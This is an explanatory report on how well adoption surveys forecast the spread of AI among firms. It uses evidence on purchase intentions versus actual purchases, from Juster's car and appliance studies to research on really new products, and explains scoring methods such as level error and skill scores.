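# How Reliable Adoption Surveys Are for Forecasting the Spread of AI

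## What adoption surveys ask and how to score their answers

Adoption surveys ask people, households or firms whether they expect to buy or use a technology, and forecasters turn the answers into estimates of how fast it will spread. The US government began running such surveys in the 1940s to forecast spending on cars, houses and other durable goods, according to *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services* (Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar, 2000). Companies also use them, and *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior* (Morwitz, 2012) cites a 1989 study in which 70 to 90 percent of market research clients regularly measured and used purchase intentions.

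Adoption questions that look alike can require people to predict either their own actions or those of society as a whole. The US Census Bureau asks American firms every two weeks, in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), whether they expect to use AI within the next six months. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20 to 23 percent did, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*. Gallup asked American adults in October 2025 when driverless cars would be in common use, and 31 percent expected this within five years, as James reports in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*. A manager answering the Census question can check the firm's budget and software contracts and has some power to make the answer come true, while a citizen answering Gallup's question has to guess what engineers, regulators and millions of other buyers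 will do.

### Four kinds of answer

A *stated intention* is a respondent's answer about whether they plan to buy or use something within a given period. Questionnaires often offer a five-point scale from "definitely will buy" to "definitely will not buy". The analyst picks a cutoff on the scale and counts respondents above it as intenders and the rest as non-intenders. Circumstances can change after the survey. Losing a job can stop a planned purchase, and, as Morwitz notes, a car breaking down can force an unplanned one. Respondents also interpret the question differently. In *Predictions Based on Consumer Surveys*, the economist F. Thomas Juster (1966) thought it likely that some people report what they would like to do rather than what they are likely to do. In a firm, the person who fills in the form may not be the one who makes the decision.

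A yes-or-no question would lose information even if respondents made no mistakes. In *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, the economist Charles Manski (1989) assumed that each respondent knows the true probability that they will act and answers yes whenever it exceeds one half. If everyone's probability is 51 percent, everyone correctly says yes, but only about half of them act. Under this assumption, an analyst can infer only that at least half of those who say yes will act and at most half of those who say no will. If a share *p* of the sample says yes, the adoption rate must lie between *p*/2 and *p*/2 + 1/2. For example, if 20 percent say yes, the adoption rate could be anywhere from 10 to 60 percent.

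A *stated probability* avoids this loss. Respondents estimate, on a numerical scale, their chance of buying or using something. Juster's version has eleven points with a verbal description at each. A household with a one-in-five chance of buying a car will probably answer no when asked whether it plans to buy one, but it can report that chance on the scale. The average of all the answers is a forecast of the adoption rate. Juster judged it a better predictor than the share of respondents who say they intend to buy, though probably an underestimate. People may misjudge their own chances. A recession or a sharp price cut can also shift many respondents' decisions in the same direction, and a larger sample doesn't average out the resulting error.

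A *societal expectation* is a respondent's prediction of when or how widely other people will adopt a technology. The respondent usually has no private knowledge of this, and the thing predicted is often vague. "Commonly used," for example, could mean a taxi service in several cities or most of the cars on the road. When ten thousand households predict their own purchases, many of the individual errors cancel out. But people asked when driverless cars will become common are all predicting the same event, so a misconception that most of them share biases the result. A societal expectation also can't substitute for a personal one. In the Gallup poll, the share who expected driverless cars to be common within five years had risen by 12 percentage points since 2018, while the share who would own or lease one had stayed at 19 percent.

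An *expert timeline* is a date or adoption level predicted by people who work in the industry or study it. They know more than the public, but they may also have something to gain from a particular answer. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, states that experts inside an organisation have more relevant information than outsiders but tend to be more biased. Good data do not necessarily make expert forecasts accurate. Oil production has long records and an undisputed physical limit, yet forecasters have repeatedly misjudged when it would begin to decline. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) reviews these predictions. Hubbert, who first made such a forecast in 1956, put the world peak between 1985 and 2000. Later forecasters kept announcing that the peak was imminent, and production kept rising.

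Analysts' market forecasts should be scored separately from survey answers. A research firm that projects headset sales may use a consumer survey alongside past sales, manufacturers' plans, expected prices and its own judgement. If the projection fails, the respondents may still have described their plans accurately. Commercial pressure can also affect the forecast. Armstrong cites a survey inside a British multinational in which 64 percent of 45 respondents agreed that forecasts were "frequently politically modified". A failed market forecast is therefore weak evidence about surveys unless the analyst has published the survey figures behind it.

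### From individual answers to an adoption rate

Stated intentions can be badly wrong about individuals and still right about the total. The reason lies in an identity that Juster used to analyse surveys of car and appliance purchases:

*A* = *p*·*r* + (1 − *p*)·*s*

Here *A* is the adoption rate at the end of the period, *p* is the share of respondents who are intenders, *r* is the share of intenders who adopt (their follow-through rate), and *s* is the adoption rate among non-intenders. The equation holds by definition, because every adopter was either an intender or a non-intender.

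In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 households that don't own a certain appliance, 200 say they will buy one within a year, so the simplest forecast is an adoption rate of 20 percent. Only 80 of those 200 buy one, but so do 120 of the 800 that said no. The forecast of 200 buyers is exactly right, even though 60 percent of the intenders didn't buy and 60 percent of the buyers had said they wouldn't. In general, the share of intenders equals the adoption rate when as many intenders fail to buy as non-intenders buy, or *p*(1 − *r*) = (1 − *p*)*s*, where *p* is the share of households that intend to buy, *r* is the share of intenders who buy, and *s* is the share of non-intenders who buy.

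Nothing guarantees that this balance will last. The table below continues the example, taking the share of intenders as the forecast each time.

| Invented case | Intenders (*p*) | Follow-through (*r*) | Non-intenders who adopt (*s*) | Adoption rate (*A*) | Forecast minus outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original survey | 20% | 40% | 15% | 20% | 0 points |
| Unplanned buying collapses | 20% | 40% | 5% | 12% | +8 points |
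| More households intend to buy | 25% | 40% | 15% | 21.25% | +3.75 points |
| More intend to buy, and unplanned buying rises too | 25% | 40% | 20% | 25% | 0 points |

In the second row, the intenders behave as they did before, and the forecast fails because of people who had said no. The third row follows from writing the identity as *A* = *s* + *p*(*r* − *s*). With *r* at 40 percent and *s* at 15 percent, each additional percentage point of intenders adds only a quarter of a point to adoption. The forecast recovers in the last row because unplanned buying has risen along with intentions. Juster likewise found in the purchase records that how well an intentions survey tracks purchases over time depends largely on how closely *p* and *s* move together. Non-intenders made most of the purchases in his data and accounted for most of the variation from one period to the next. Armstrong and colleagues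 explain that non-intenders seldom buy but are often by far the largest group.

A survey can therefore predict total adoption accurately even if individual respondents mispredict their own behaviour. At the start of 2025, about 9 percent of firms in the BTOS planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found adoption in line with that figure by the end of June. These totals do not show whether the firms that planned to use AI were the ones that did.

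Surveys also differ in which firms they ask about future use. The Census Bureau puts its six-month question to all firms, including those that already use AI, which follow through just by continuing to use it. The Dallas Fed, the regional central bank that covers Texas, asks firms whether they use AI now. Those that do not can answer either that they plan to within 12 months or that they have no plans. To forecast adoption from the Dallas Fed's answers, an analyst has to add the planners to the current users and assume that no current user stops. A follow-through rate from one survey therefore does not apply directly to the other.

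### Scoring a forecast

The most obvious score is the level error, the forecast adoption rate minus the actual one. If firms' answers imply that 8 percent will use the technology and 6 percent do, the level error is two percentage points. Whether that is small depends on how much adoption changed over the forecast period.

Suppose adoption stood at 5 percent when the survey took place. If the firms predicted 8 percent and the outcome was 6, they missed the level by two points and predicted three times the actual growth. If they predicted 13 percent and the outcome was 15, they also missed the level by two points, but they predicted eight of the ten points of growth. The change error (predicted change minus actual change) always equals the level error in percentage points, because the starting level cancels out. Dividing the change error by the actual change distinguishes the two cases, since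 the miss is 200 percent of the actual change in the first and 20 percent in the second.

Businesses' expectations about AI can be close to the actual level of use but far from its actual growth. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports that their six-month expectations came within two percentage points of actual use on average. But in the third quarter of 2023 they expected the share of businesses using AI to grow by more than a quarter, and it grew by 14 percent, according to TechInformed's coverage of the same research.

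A third measure, skill, compares the survey with a forecast that anyone could have made without it. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, defines a skill score as the gain in accuracy over a reference forecast, divided by the gain that a perfect forecast would have achieved. For absolute errors this reduces to:

Skill = 1 − (mean absolute error of the survey ÷ mean absolute error of the reference forecast)

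A perfect survey scores 1, a survey no better than the reference scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The easiest reference to beat is the no-change forecast, which keeps adoption at its present level. A simple trend forecast adds the most recent change to the present level. The next table shows scores for both invented cases, assuming adoption rose in the preceding period by half a point in the slow case and by four points in the fast one.

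| | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption at the time of the survey | 5% | 5% |
| Survey forecast | 8% | 13% |
| No-change forecast | 5% | 5% |
| Trend forecast | 5.5% | 9% |
| Outcome | 6% | 15% |
| Level error of the survey, ignoring sign | 2 points | 2 points |
| Skill against no change | −1 | 0.8 |
| Skill against the trend | −3 | 0.67 |

In the slow case a forecaster would have done better to ignore the survey.

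The no-change forecast can be hard to beat. Armstrong describes a test on 98 annual series of consumer product sales, with forecasts up to five years ahead, in which it was as accurate as any of the five other extrapolation methods. But a high success rate can be misleading, as another of Armstrong's examples shows. In 1884 a US Army sergeant, J. P. Finley, issued 934 forecasts of whether a tornado would occur, and 98.2 percent were correct. Forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.5 percent of the time, but it would have missed all 14 tornadoes, of which Finley predicted 11. Similarly, a no-change forecast can outscore an adoption survey over many quiet periods and still fail in the one period when a technology takes off, which may be the only one a planner cares about.

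For a technology that is already spreading, the trend is harder to beat than the no-change forecast. Any forecast of growth beats the no-change forecast as long as the predicted growth is less than twice the actual growth, so a survey can show positive skill merely because its respondents know that adoption is growing. But trends do not continue indefinitely, and Armstrong and colleagues compromised with their wireless telephone data by adding only half of the historical growth rate to the last observed level.

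Skill scores should be based on several forecasts, because a single score can be extreme when its denominator is small. In the slow case above, the trend forecast missed by only half a point, so a two-point miss by the survey produced a skill of −3. Small samples also bias the score. Wheatcroft gives an example, using squared errors, in which two forecasting systems are equally good by construction, but the expected skill of one against the other over *N* forecasts is 1 − *N*/(*N* − 2) rather than zero. With ten forecasts, that is −0.25. Sampling noise in the survey also makes its forecasts harder to score. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organisation, puts the standard errors of BTOS estimates for single industries at roughly one to three percentage points, as large as many of the changes the survey would have to predict.

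### The S-shaped curve

Adoption of a successful technology usually follows an S-shaped curve, growing slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as it nears a ceiling. In the standard version, the logistic curve, adoption grows at the rate *k*·*A*·(1 − *A*/*L*), where *A* is current adoption, *k* the initial growth rate and *L* the ceiling. While *A* is far below *L*, growth is almost exponential, and errors grow with it. If true adoption is 1 percent and a survey puts it at 1.25 percent, the gap grows from a quarter of a point to about four points after four doublings. The ceiling is even harder to estimate because, as Sandberg and colleagues show, early data contain much information about *k* but very little about *L* or when growth will start to slow. Fitting the curve by computer does not solve this problem, since the fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows,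 according to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods. Early figures also come from early adopters, and if the majority behaves differently, those figures may be no guide to where adoption will level off.

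## How often people do what they say they intend, and why new products are harder

Whether a survey can forecast any part of that curve depends on how closely behaviour follows stated intentions. Psychologists have studied this for decades, often with behaviour such as exercising or taking medication. They usually report the relationship as a correlation, where 0 means that intentions are no guide to behaviour and 1 means that they predict it perfectly. *The Theory of Reasoned Action* (Sheppard, Hartwick and Warshaw, 1988) averaged the results for 87 behaviours and found a correlation of 0.53. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reports the same figure from a later synthesis of 422 studies. Intentions predicted behaviour better than attitudes, social norms or personality did. Even so, Sheeran and Webb estimate that people carry out only about half of their intentions.

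Intentions and behaviour can be correlated even if intentions have no influence on behaviour. People who already exercise, for example, will both intend to exercise and do it. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, therefore collected 47 experiments in which researchers raised the intentions of a randomly chosen group and compared its later behaviour with that of a control group. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. Intentions do influence behaviour, but an advertising campaign that makes many more people say they will buy a product may add far fewer buyers. The first figure is measured against the spread of intentions and the second against the spread of behaviour, so their ratio can't be used to convert survey answers into forecasts.

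### What the correlation implies for a forecast

A correlation measures how well intentions separate the people who act from those who don't. It gives no information about whether the answers are too high or too low on average. For yes-or-no answers, the symbols of the earlier identity make this visible:

Correlation = (*r* − *s*) · √[ *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *A*(1 − *A*) ]

As before, *p* is the share of intenders, *r* their follow-through rate, *s* the adoption rate among non-intenders and *A* the overall adoption rate. Suppose that 20 percent of respondents say they will buy a product and that the correlation is exactly 0.53. All of the following outcomes fit these two figures.

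| Invented case | Intenders (*p*) | Follow-through (*r*) | Non-intenders who adopt (*s*) | Adoption rate (*A*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey too high | 20% | 42% | 2% | 10% |
| Survey correct | 20% | 62% | 9% | 20% |
| Survey too low | 20% | 79% | 18% | 30% |

The same correlation can occur when the number of buyers is half or one and a half times the forecast. A forecast can also be accurate when the correlation is weak. In the appliance example of the previous section, the survey predicted the total exactly, but the correlation was only 0.25. A correlation of 0.53 does imply that intenders are much more likely to adopt than non-intenders, almost seven times as likely in the middle row. This helps a company decide whom to approach, but a forecaster of the total needs *r* and *s* themselves, and has to take them from earlier surveys of similar products.

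Sheeran and Webb attribute most of the gap between intentions and behaviour to people who intend to act and don't. In Juster's purchase records, more of the gap came from people who bought without intending to, probably because non-intenders were a much larger share of the sample. Many participants in a study of exercise intend to exercise, while few households intend to buy a car in any given half-year. Business surveys about AI are closer to the car case, because about a fifth of firms expect to use it.

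### Why people do not follow through

Sun and Morwitz (2010), in *Stated intentions and purchase behavior*, distinguish three sources of error: respondents misreport their intentions, their intentions change after the survey, and they don't always act even on intentions they reported accurately and haven't changed. These errors skew forecasts in different directions.

Sheeran and Webb conclude that the stability of an intention, which researchers measure by asking the same people twice, is the best indicator of whether someone will act on it. Stable intentions still predicted behaviour well six years later. Doing something a few times helps to stabilise intentions because people learn what it involves. After hundreds of times, however, they act from habit, and their stated intentions become a poorer guide again. Respondents to a survey about a new technology mostly have no experience of it,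 so their intentions have had little chance to settle.

Changed circumstances can raise or lower adoption. Morwitz mentions delayed launches, disappointing quality ratings and higher interest rates as reasons people abandon a planned purchase. Sun and Morwitz give an example of the opposite, in which a manufacturer cuts its computer prices by 30 percent some months after a survey. Respondents couldn't have taken the cut into account, and many who said no will now buy.

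Smaller obstacles, such as a product being out of stock or the right model taking longer to find than the buyer expected, mostly reduce follow-through. People also forget. In one experiment that Sheeran and Webb describe, 8 percent of young, healthy participants forgot to carry out an intended action after a five-second delay, and 24 percent forgot when the experimenters divided their attention. Plans with several steps are especially likely to fail because people can put off each step.

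Old habits can stop people from using a product even after they buy it. Labrecque, Wood and colleagues (2016), in *Habit slips*, asked consumers about products they had bought and intended to use. When they failed to use a product, the reason a quarter of the time was that they had slipped back into old habits. People used new products effectively when they fitted them into an existing habit. A forecaster who counts purchases will miss this problem, which matters for any survey that defines adoption as use.

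Biased answers usually make a survey too optimistic about new products. Respondents overreport behaviour that sounds good, and Sun and Morwitz note that people often exaggerate their demand for new products, especially high-tech ones. Some respondents want to finish the questionnaire, so they pick the first answer that seems reasonable or agree with whatever the question suggests. Sun and Morwitz model the result by assuming that some respondents have an answer ready regardless of their real preferences, and that each person reports the higher of the ready answer and their true intention.

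Suppose 10 percent of people truly intend to buy, and an independent 15 percent would say yes whether or not they intend to. Then 23.5 percent will say yes (1 − 0.90 × 0.85). A larger sample would estimate that 23.5 percent more precisely but wouldn't bring the forecast any closer to 10 percent. The model assumes that no one underreports their intentions, so it isn't evidence that underreporting never happens, and Sun and Morwitz don't claim that it describes what respondents think. They fitted it to data on cars and personal computers, where it predicted individual purchases better than earlier models that left out one or more of the three sources of error.

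The last cause is that people find it easier to imagine the benefits of a product than the work of using it. Meyer and Zhao (2007), in *The Psychology of Intuitive Forecasts of New Product Utility*, describe research in which participants preferred products with more features at first sight, but were more satisfied with simpler ones after trying them. In their own experiment, participants learned to play an arcade game with one set of controls. Before playing for money, half of them could bid for a version that added a second set. Although 84 percent bid enough to get it, the most common usage rate among buyers was 17 percent, too low for them to become good with the new controls. Buyers earned less than a comparison group that never had the option.

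Few of the buyers practised enough to find out whether the controls were better, which weakens the argument that they were making a reasonable gamble. They did buy the product, so a survey of their purchase intentions might have been quite accurate, but they overestimated how much they would use it. The same enthusiasm can therefore make a forecast of the depth of use badly wrong even when the forecast of the adoption rate is accurate.

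### How being asked changes behaviour

Asking people whether they intend to buy a product can make them more likely to buy it. Sun and Morwitz cite two studies in which people asked about their intentions bought more than similar people who were not asked. In one of the studies, the effect was weaker among people with more experience of the product, so questions about a new technology may influence respondents more than questions about a familiar one.

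Follow-through rates are difficult to use in forecasts because they come from people who have taken part in a survey, while most of the population being forecast hasn't. Surveyed and unsurveyed customers can't be compared directly, since nobody knows the intentions of people who were never asked. In *Do Intentions Really Predict Behavior?*, Chandon, Morwitz and Reinartz (2005) used the surveyed customers to work out how intentions depended on characteristics that a company already had on record, such as past purchases. They then used those characteristics to estimate what both groups' intentions would have been before any survey. The correlation between these estimates and later purchases was 58 percent higher among the surveyed customers.

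If that ratio applied generally, a correlation of 0.53 among survey participants would correspond to about 0.34 among everyone else. This is only a rough guide, because the 58 percent refers to estimated rather than stated intentions. A higher correlation also doesn't have to mean higher sales. Being asked may make people who were inclined to buy more likely to do so and reluctant people less likely, which could leave total sales unchanged. Even then, a forecaster who applies a panel's follow-through rate to the whole market would overestimate how many of the people who intend to buy will do so.

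*Learning, Thinking, Buying, Using* (Alexander, 2008) cites a study in which asking bank customers about their attitudes to the bank influenced their behaviour for a year. The effect was largest several months after the survey, so waiting a few months before checking what people did does not avoid it.

### Intending, expecting and using

Much research on technology adoption measures whether people intend to use a technology, but not whether they go on to use it. Many of these studies follow the technology acceptance model, which the information systems researcher Fred Davis developed in the 1980s to explain why people accept or reject a computer system. The model treats intention as the immediate cause of use. In *The importance of behavioral outcomes*, Hulland and Houston (2021), two editors of a marketing journal, call the failure to measure behaviour one of their main frustrations and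 say they often reject such papers without sending them to reviewers.

An early exception shows how much the timing of the question matters. Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw (*User Acceptance of Computer Technology*, 1989) gave 107 business students a one-hour introduction to a word processor, then asked whether they intended to use it. The answers correlated only 0.35 with the use the students reported 14 weeks later. Intentions they stated at the end of the 14 weeks correlated 0.63 with their use at that time. By then the students knew the program, and those already using it only had to say they would continue, like the current AI users in the Census Bureau's survey.

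Mahardika, Thomas and colleagues (2019) argue in *Predicting consumers' trial/adoption of new technology* that surveys about new technology should ask "do you expect to" rather than "do you intend to". An intention is a plan, while an expectation is an estimate of what one will actually do, obstacles included. In their example, a young scholar may intend to publish in a leading journal without expecting to succeed.

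Mahardika and colleagues base their argument on a distinction between actions fully under a person's control and goals that something might prevent. In a 1984 study by Warshaw and Davis, people's intentions and expectations predicted controllable actions about equally well, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.44. For goals, the correlation was 0.31 for expectations and only 0.09 for intentions. Mahardika and colleagues class installing a new version of familiar software as a controllable action. They class buying an unfamiliar statistics program as a goal, because the buyer can foresee having to learn it. They also cite two studies of new technology by Venkatesh and colleagues in which expectations predicted behaviour better than intentions did.

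Across all kinds of behaviour, the advantage of asking about expectations is much less clear. Sheppard and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.57 for expectations and 0.49 for intentions, and did not consider the difference reliable. This may be partly because respondents don't keep the two questions apart. In *What Do Intention Scales Measure?*, Davis and Warshaw (1992) tested 203 American students on 16 behaviours and found that they answered questions about intentions with their expectations 43.6 percent of the time. For spilling food or drink, which hardly anyone plans to do, the share was 72.7 percent. If many people treat an intention question as an expectation question, comparing the two will understate the real difference.

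The best reason to ask people what they expect to do, rather than what they intend to do, is that adopting a new technology usually involves obstacles they can foresee. The Census Bureau already words its question to firms this way. A survey can go further and ask for a numerical probability, as a later section discusses. No wording helps with obstacles that respondents can't foresee, and new products tend to have more of those.

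### Follow-through on really new products

Marketing researchers have distinguished *really new products* from incremental improvements since the late 1980s, according to *Consumers' Response to Really New Products* (Feurer and colleagues, 2021). The marketing researcher Steve Hoeffler defines a really new product as one that lets people do things they can't easily do now, but requires them to change their behaviour and leaves them unsure what the benefits will be and how to weigh them against the costs. Alexander, John Lynch and Qing Wang tested whether people follow through less often on their intentions for these products than for incremental improvements.

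In August and September 2004, Alexander invited 12,237 members of an American online panel to take part, and 2,692 agreed. They marked which of 28 communication and entertainment products they owned and which of the others they intended to acquire within six months. For each intended purchase they rated four statements, one for each part of Hoeffler's definition, on a five-point scale. Alexander added the four ratings to get a newness score between 4 and 20, then averaged the scores for each product.

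Flat-screen televisions had the lowest newness score, 8.87, and blogging services the highest, 11.77. Newness here is different from a product's age. Flat-screen and streaming television came onto the market in the same year, but streaming television had the second-highest score, while people watched flat screens the same way they had watched earlier televisions. The scores span less than three points on a scale of sixteen, so the study compares somewhat newer products with somewhat more familiar ones, and none of the 28 was at either extreme.

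The first result was that people were reluctant even to form an intention to acquire newer products. Respondents who didn't own a product were more than four times as likely to say they would acquire it if it was among the least new as if it was among the newest. So a forecaster gets lower numbers for newer products even before correcting the raw answers.

About four months after the first survey, Alexander wrote to the 1,622 people who had intended to acquire at least one of 22 products (ten incrementally new and twelve really new). The 620 who replied had stated 1,738 intentions in total. The estimated follow-through rate was between 28 and 37 percent for flat-screen televisions and between 13 and 19 percent for blogging services. Both are well below the half that Sheeran and Webb give for intentions in general, although the respondents still had about two of the six months left to follow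 through. Taking part in the first survey may also have made them more likely to buy than other people with the same intentions.

The gap between more familiar and newer products widened with time. About one month after the first survey, a product's newness made no measurable difference to whether people who intended to buy it had done so. After that, among those who had not yet bought, the odds of a purchase roughly doubled each month for products at the low end of the newness scores. For products at the high end, the odds fell by about 30 percent a month, although that decline was just short of statistical significance in the basic analysis.

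The evidence that the gap widens over time is stronger than the evidence for an overall difference in follow-through. The basic analysis treated the 1,738 intentions as separate observations, but newness varied only between the 22 products, which can make a result look more certain than it is. When Alexander repeated the analysis with products as the unit, newness had a significant effect on follow-through only if the analysis also accounted for each product's price and how many respondents already owned it. The widening over time remained significant with or without those adjustments.

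Alexander explains the pattern with construal theory, a psychological theory that benefits dominate people's thinking when an action is far off and practical difficulties dominate when it is close. The dissertation gives a numerical example of why this should hurt really new products more. Suppose benefits count double at the time of the survey and costs count double at the time of purchase. A familiar product with a benefit of 1 and a cost of 1 is worth 2 − 1 = 1 at first and 1 − 2 = −1 later. A really new product with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 3 also starts at 4 − 3 = 1, but ends at 2 − 6 = −4. The two products would look equally promising in an intentions survey, but many more people would drop their plans to buy the really new one.

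But the theory implies that follow-through should decline over time for all products, and for the familiar ones it rose. Alexander looked for further causes in a study of 107 business students, 79 of whom completed both sessions. Those who intended to acquire a newer product were less likely to have thought about exactly where and when they would get it. In the following weeks, the students also came across less new information about newer products, and their opinions of those products began to come to mind more slowly. Any of these could make an intention fade, but the study didn't establish which does. Differences in exposure to information did not explain why the opinions came to mind more slowly.

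How people will use a product remains uncertain even after they acquire it. Alexander, Lynch and Wang also asked people who were within a week of acquiring a new technology how they expected to use it, and compared the answers with their actual use. The newer the product, the worse the predictions were. People who expected to use more features than average overestimated their use, and people who expected to use fewer underestimated it, with both errors larger for newer products. Predictions of time spent using the product showed a similar pattern.

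Noisier predictions for newer products would produce errors in both directions, because unusually high guesses would tend to be too high and unusually low ones too low. This differs from the one-sided enthusiasm in Meyer and Zhao's game. The average prediction of use could still be about right, but a forecaster could not assume that the people who predict heavy use would become the heavy users.

Alexander concludes that forecasters should discount stated intentions to buy really new products more than intentions to buy familiar ones, and that the discount should grow with the forecast horizon. This is sound for sales in the months after a survey, but it doesn't show how widely a product will eventually be adopted. In 2004 only 3 percent of the respondents used streaming television and few of the others intended to, yet it later became one of the most common ways to watch video.

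### Whether AI tools are really new products

Alexander's survey took place 18 years before the release of ChatGPT, but its four questions also apply to AI tools. There is a good case that these tools are really new, because they let people do things they could not easily do before, such as producing working software without being able to program. Using them for more than occasional help requires a firm to reorganise tasks, train staff and check the output. The benefits vary from task to task and are hard to know in advance. The trade-off is uncertain too, because a firm knows the price of a subscription but not the harm done by errors that nobody notices.

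The case against starts with how easy AI is to try. Anyone who can type a question can use a chatbot, often for free, and find out within minutes whether it helps with a particular task. Labrecque and colleagues found that new products succeed when they become part of an existing habit, and companies build AI into word processors, search engines and other software that people already open every day. One condition Alexander found with really new products was a lack of new information after the survey, which hardly applies to AI because it is constantly in the news. He expected that a company able to surround its product with information might sustain people's early intentions.

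AI is close to an incremental product for a firm whose employees will draft emails with an assistant inside their existing software, but a really new one for a firm that plans to hand its customer service or bookkeeping to AI agents. A survey that asks only whether a business will use AI combines these two kinds of use, although their errors probably run in opposite directions. Stated intentions could be too low for the simple uses, because many firms that plan nothing will become users when a supplier adds a feature or an employee starts experimenting. For the demanding uses, intentions are likely to be too high, and more so at twelve months than at three. Alexander's percentages can't be used to convert intentions into adoption rates for either kind of use, because they describe consumers buying gadgets and services in 2004.

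A product may also keep seeming new to people who haven't adopted it. When Alexander collected newness ratings again more than a year after the first survey, the 13 products on both lists ranked in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.86. People without a handheld organiser still rated it among the newer products, although the technology was old by then. Firms that don't yet use AI may likewise see it as a really new product long after their competitors have stopped. If so, a follow-through rate measured among the first firms that intended to adopt AI could be too high for those that still haven't adopted it.

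## Cars and household appliances: buying intentions checked against purchases

Cars and household appliances are a comparatively easy test for a survey of buying intentions, because most households know what a refrigerator does and roughly what it costs. The record also goes back to 1945, when the Federal Reserve Board sponsored the first systematic survey of American households' buying plans. The University of Michigan's Survey Research Center carried out that survey every year, and the Census Bureau started its own in 1959, as Juster (1966) recounts in *Introduction and Summary*.

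Economists soon disagreed about whether the answers were useful. Arthur Okun studied the years 1948 to 1955 and found that buying intentions helped to predict spending on durable goods, while questions about general optimism hardly did. Eva Mueller studied 1952 to 1961 and found the reverse. When Juster extended Mueller's data to 1965, the advantage of the optimism questions shrank considerably. Intentions from the Census Bureau's survey gave him quite good forecasts for 1959 to 1965, but he still concluded that nobody had shown either kind of question to predict consistently.

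### Thirteen products and five versions of the question

Juster suspected that the fault lay partly in how surveys asked about intentions, and tested this in a study for the National Bureau of Economic Research. As Juster (1964) describes in *Introduction and Summary*, about 33,000 households received a questionnaire in April 1958. All had volunteered through Consumers Union, an organisation that tests products for its subscribers. Juster divided them at random into five groups and varied the question about buying plans between the groups. Some households said what they would buy within six months and others within twelve, and some had to distinguish definite plans from probable or possible ones. About 20,000 households reported their purchases six months later, and about 16,000 did so again after a year.

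These households were younger, richer and better educated than average, and many looked up their own records to answer, so their plans were probably more reliable than other people's. Even so, the share that followed through varied widely by product. Of the households that definitely planned to buy a given product within twelve months, 76 percent did so for cars, 60 percent for refrigerators, 41 percent for televisions and 40 percent for garbage disposal units.

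Juster compared the purchase rates of intenders and non-intenders for thirteen products, over six and twelve months, using seven definitions of an intender. Intenders bought at a higher rate in all 182 comparisons, so the survey answers always gave some information about who would buy.

His second finding was that purchase rates were lower among both intenders and non-intenders when a question classified more households as intenders. The figures for cars in *Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability* (Juster, 1964) show how this happens. The table covers purchases in the first six months, when 19.1 percent of the households bought a car. The rates for non-intenders are calculated from that total and Juster's figures for intenders.

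| Who counts as an intender | Share of households | Intenders who bought | Non-intenders who bought | Intenders' share of all purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definite plans within a year | 8.1% | 56.6% | 15.8% | 24% |
| Definite, probable or possible purchase within a year | 31.0% | 34.9% | 12.0% | 57% |

The two rows differ only in which group includes the households that called a purchase probable or possible. About 27 percent of these households bought a car, a lower rate than among households with definite plans but a higher rate than among the rest. Moving them from the group without plans to the group with plans therefore lowers the purchase rate in both groups and narrows the gap between them from 41 percentage points to 23.

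A follow-through rate therefore depends on the survey question as well as the product. A forecaster who applied the first row's 56.6 percent to the 31 percent of households in the second row that intended to buy a car would predict that 17.5 percent of all households would intend to buy one and then do so. The actual figure was 10.8 percent.

### Who did most of the buying

For most of the thirteen products, households with definite plans to buy made only 20 to 30 percent of the purchases in the first six months. Including households that had called a purchase probable or possible raised the share to between 40 and 50 percent. At least half the purchases came from households that hadn't called one even possible, and their share was larger over twelve months.

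In the invented appliance survey described earlier, a change among non-intenders was enough to make the forecast wrong. Juster mentions a confidential market research study in which purchases of a product changed by about 20 percent between two periods. The only visible shift in the answers was between people who were "not interested" and people who were interested but had no plans to buy, so a survey that counted only intenders would not have detected it.

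In one test on data over time, intentions explained only about a third of the variation in purchases. To gauge what households that did not plan to buy would do, Juster then tried the share of households that answered "don't know" in the Census Bureau's car survey. He reasoned that when more people are unsure, people who say no are probably also closer to buying. This measure accounted for much of the variation that intentions had left unexplained. But he had only eleven observations, which covered overlapping years, and he had to assume a purchase probability for each type of answer. He called the result suggestive but inconclusive, and acknowledged that other plausible assumptions would have made it less striking.

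Non-intenders may have bought so much because of unforeseeable accidents and breakdowns, which no survey question could have revealed in advance. Or many of these households may have known that they might buy, in which case a better question could have identified them.

### What respondents mean by yes

Juster thought the second explanation was at least partly right. In his view, a household that says it intends to buy is reporting that its chance of buying exceeds some threshold, which depends on the wording of the question. Manski's later model put the threshold at one half. For the broadest question, Juster used purchases over six months to estimate much lower thresholds, roughly 25 percent for cars and 10 percent for garbage disposal units. The threshold also varies between respondents. One might report a "plan" to buy a car only if the purchase is already in the budget, while another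 might report one when the chance of buying is one in four.

Juster tested this idea against a more obvious reading, that people who plan to buy within six months just plan to buy sooner than people who plan to buy within twelve. If so, the six-month planners should buy more in the first half of the year and less in the second. If the answers express probabilities instead, the six-month planners could buy more in both halves. The six-month planners did buy more televisions in both halves. In the second half, 26 percent of them bought one, compared with 18 percent of those asked about twelve months.

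Across the thirteen products, Juster had 52 comparisons in which the two readings predicted different results. The difference was too small to matter in 17 of them, and the probability reading was right in 24 of the other 35. The statistically reliable exceptions all involved cars, and Juster suggests that some buyers were waiting for the new models that arrived each autumn. Overall, respondents take a phrase like "within six months" partly as a guide to how sure they need to be before saying yes, so forecasters shouldn't treat the answers as dates.

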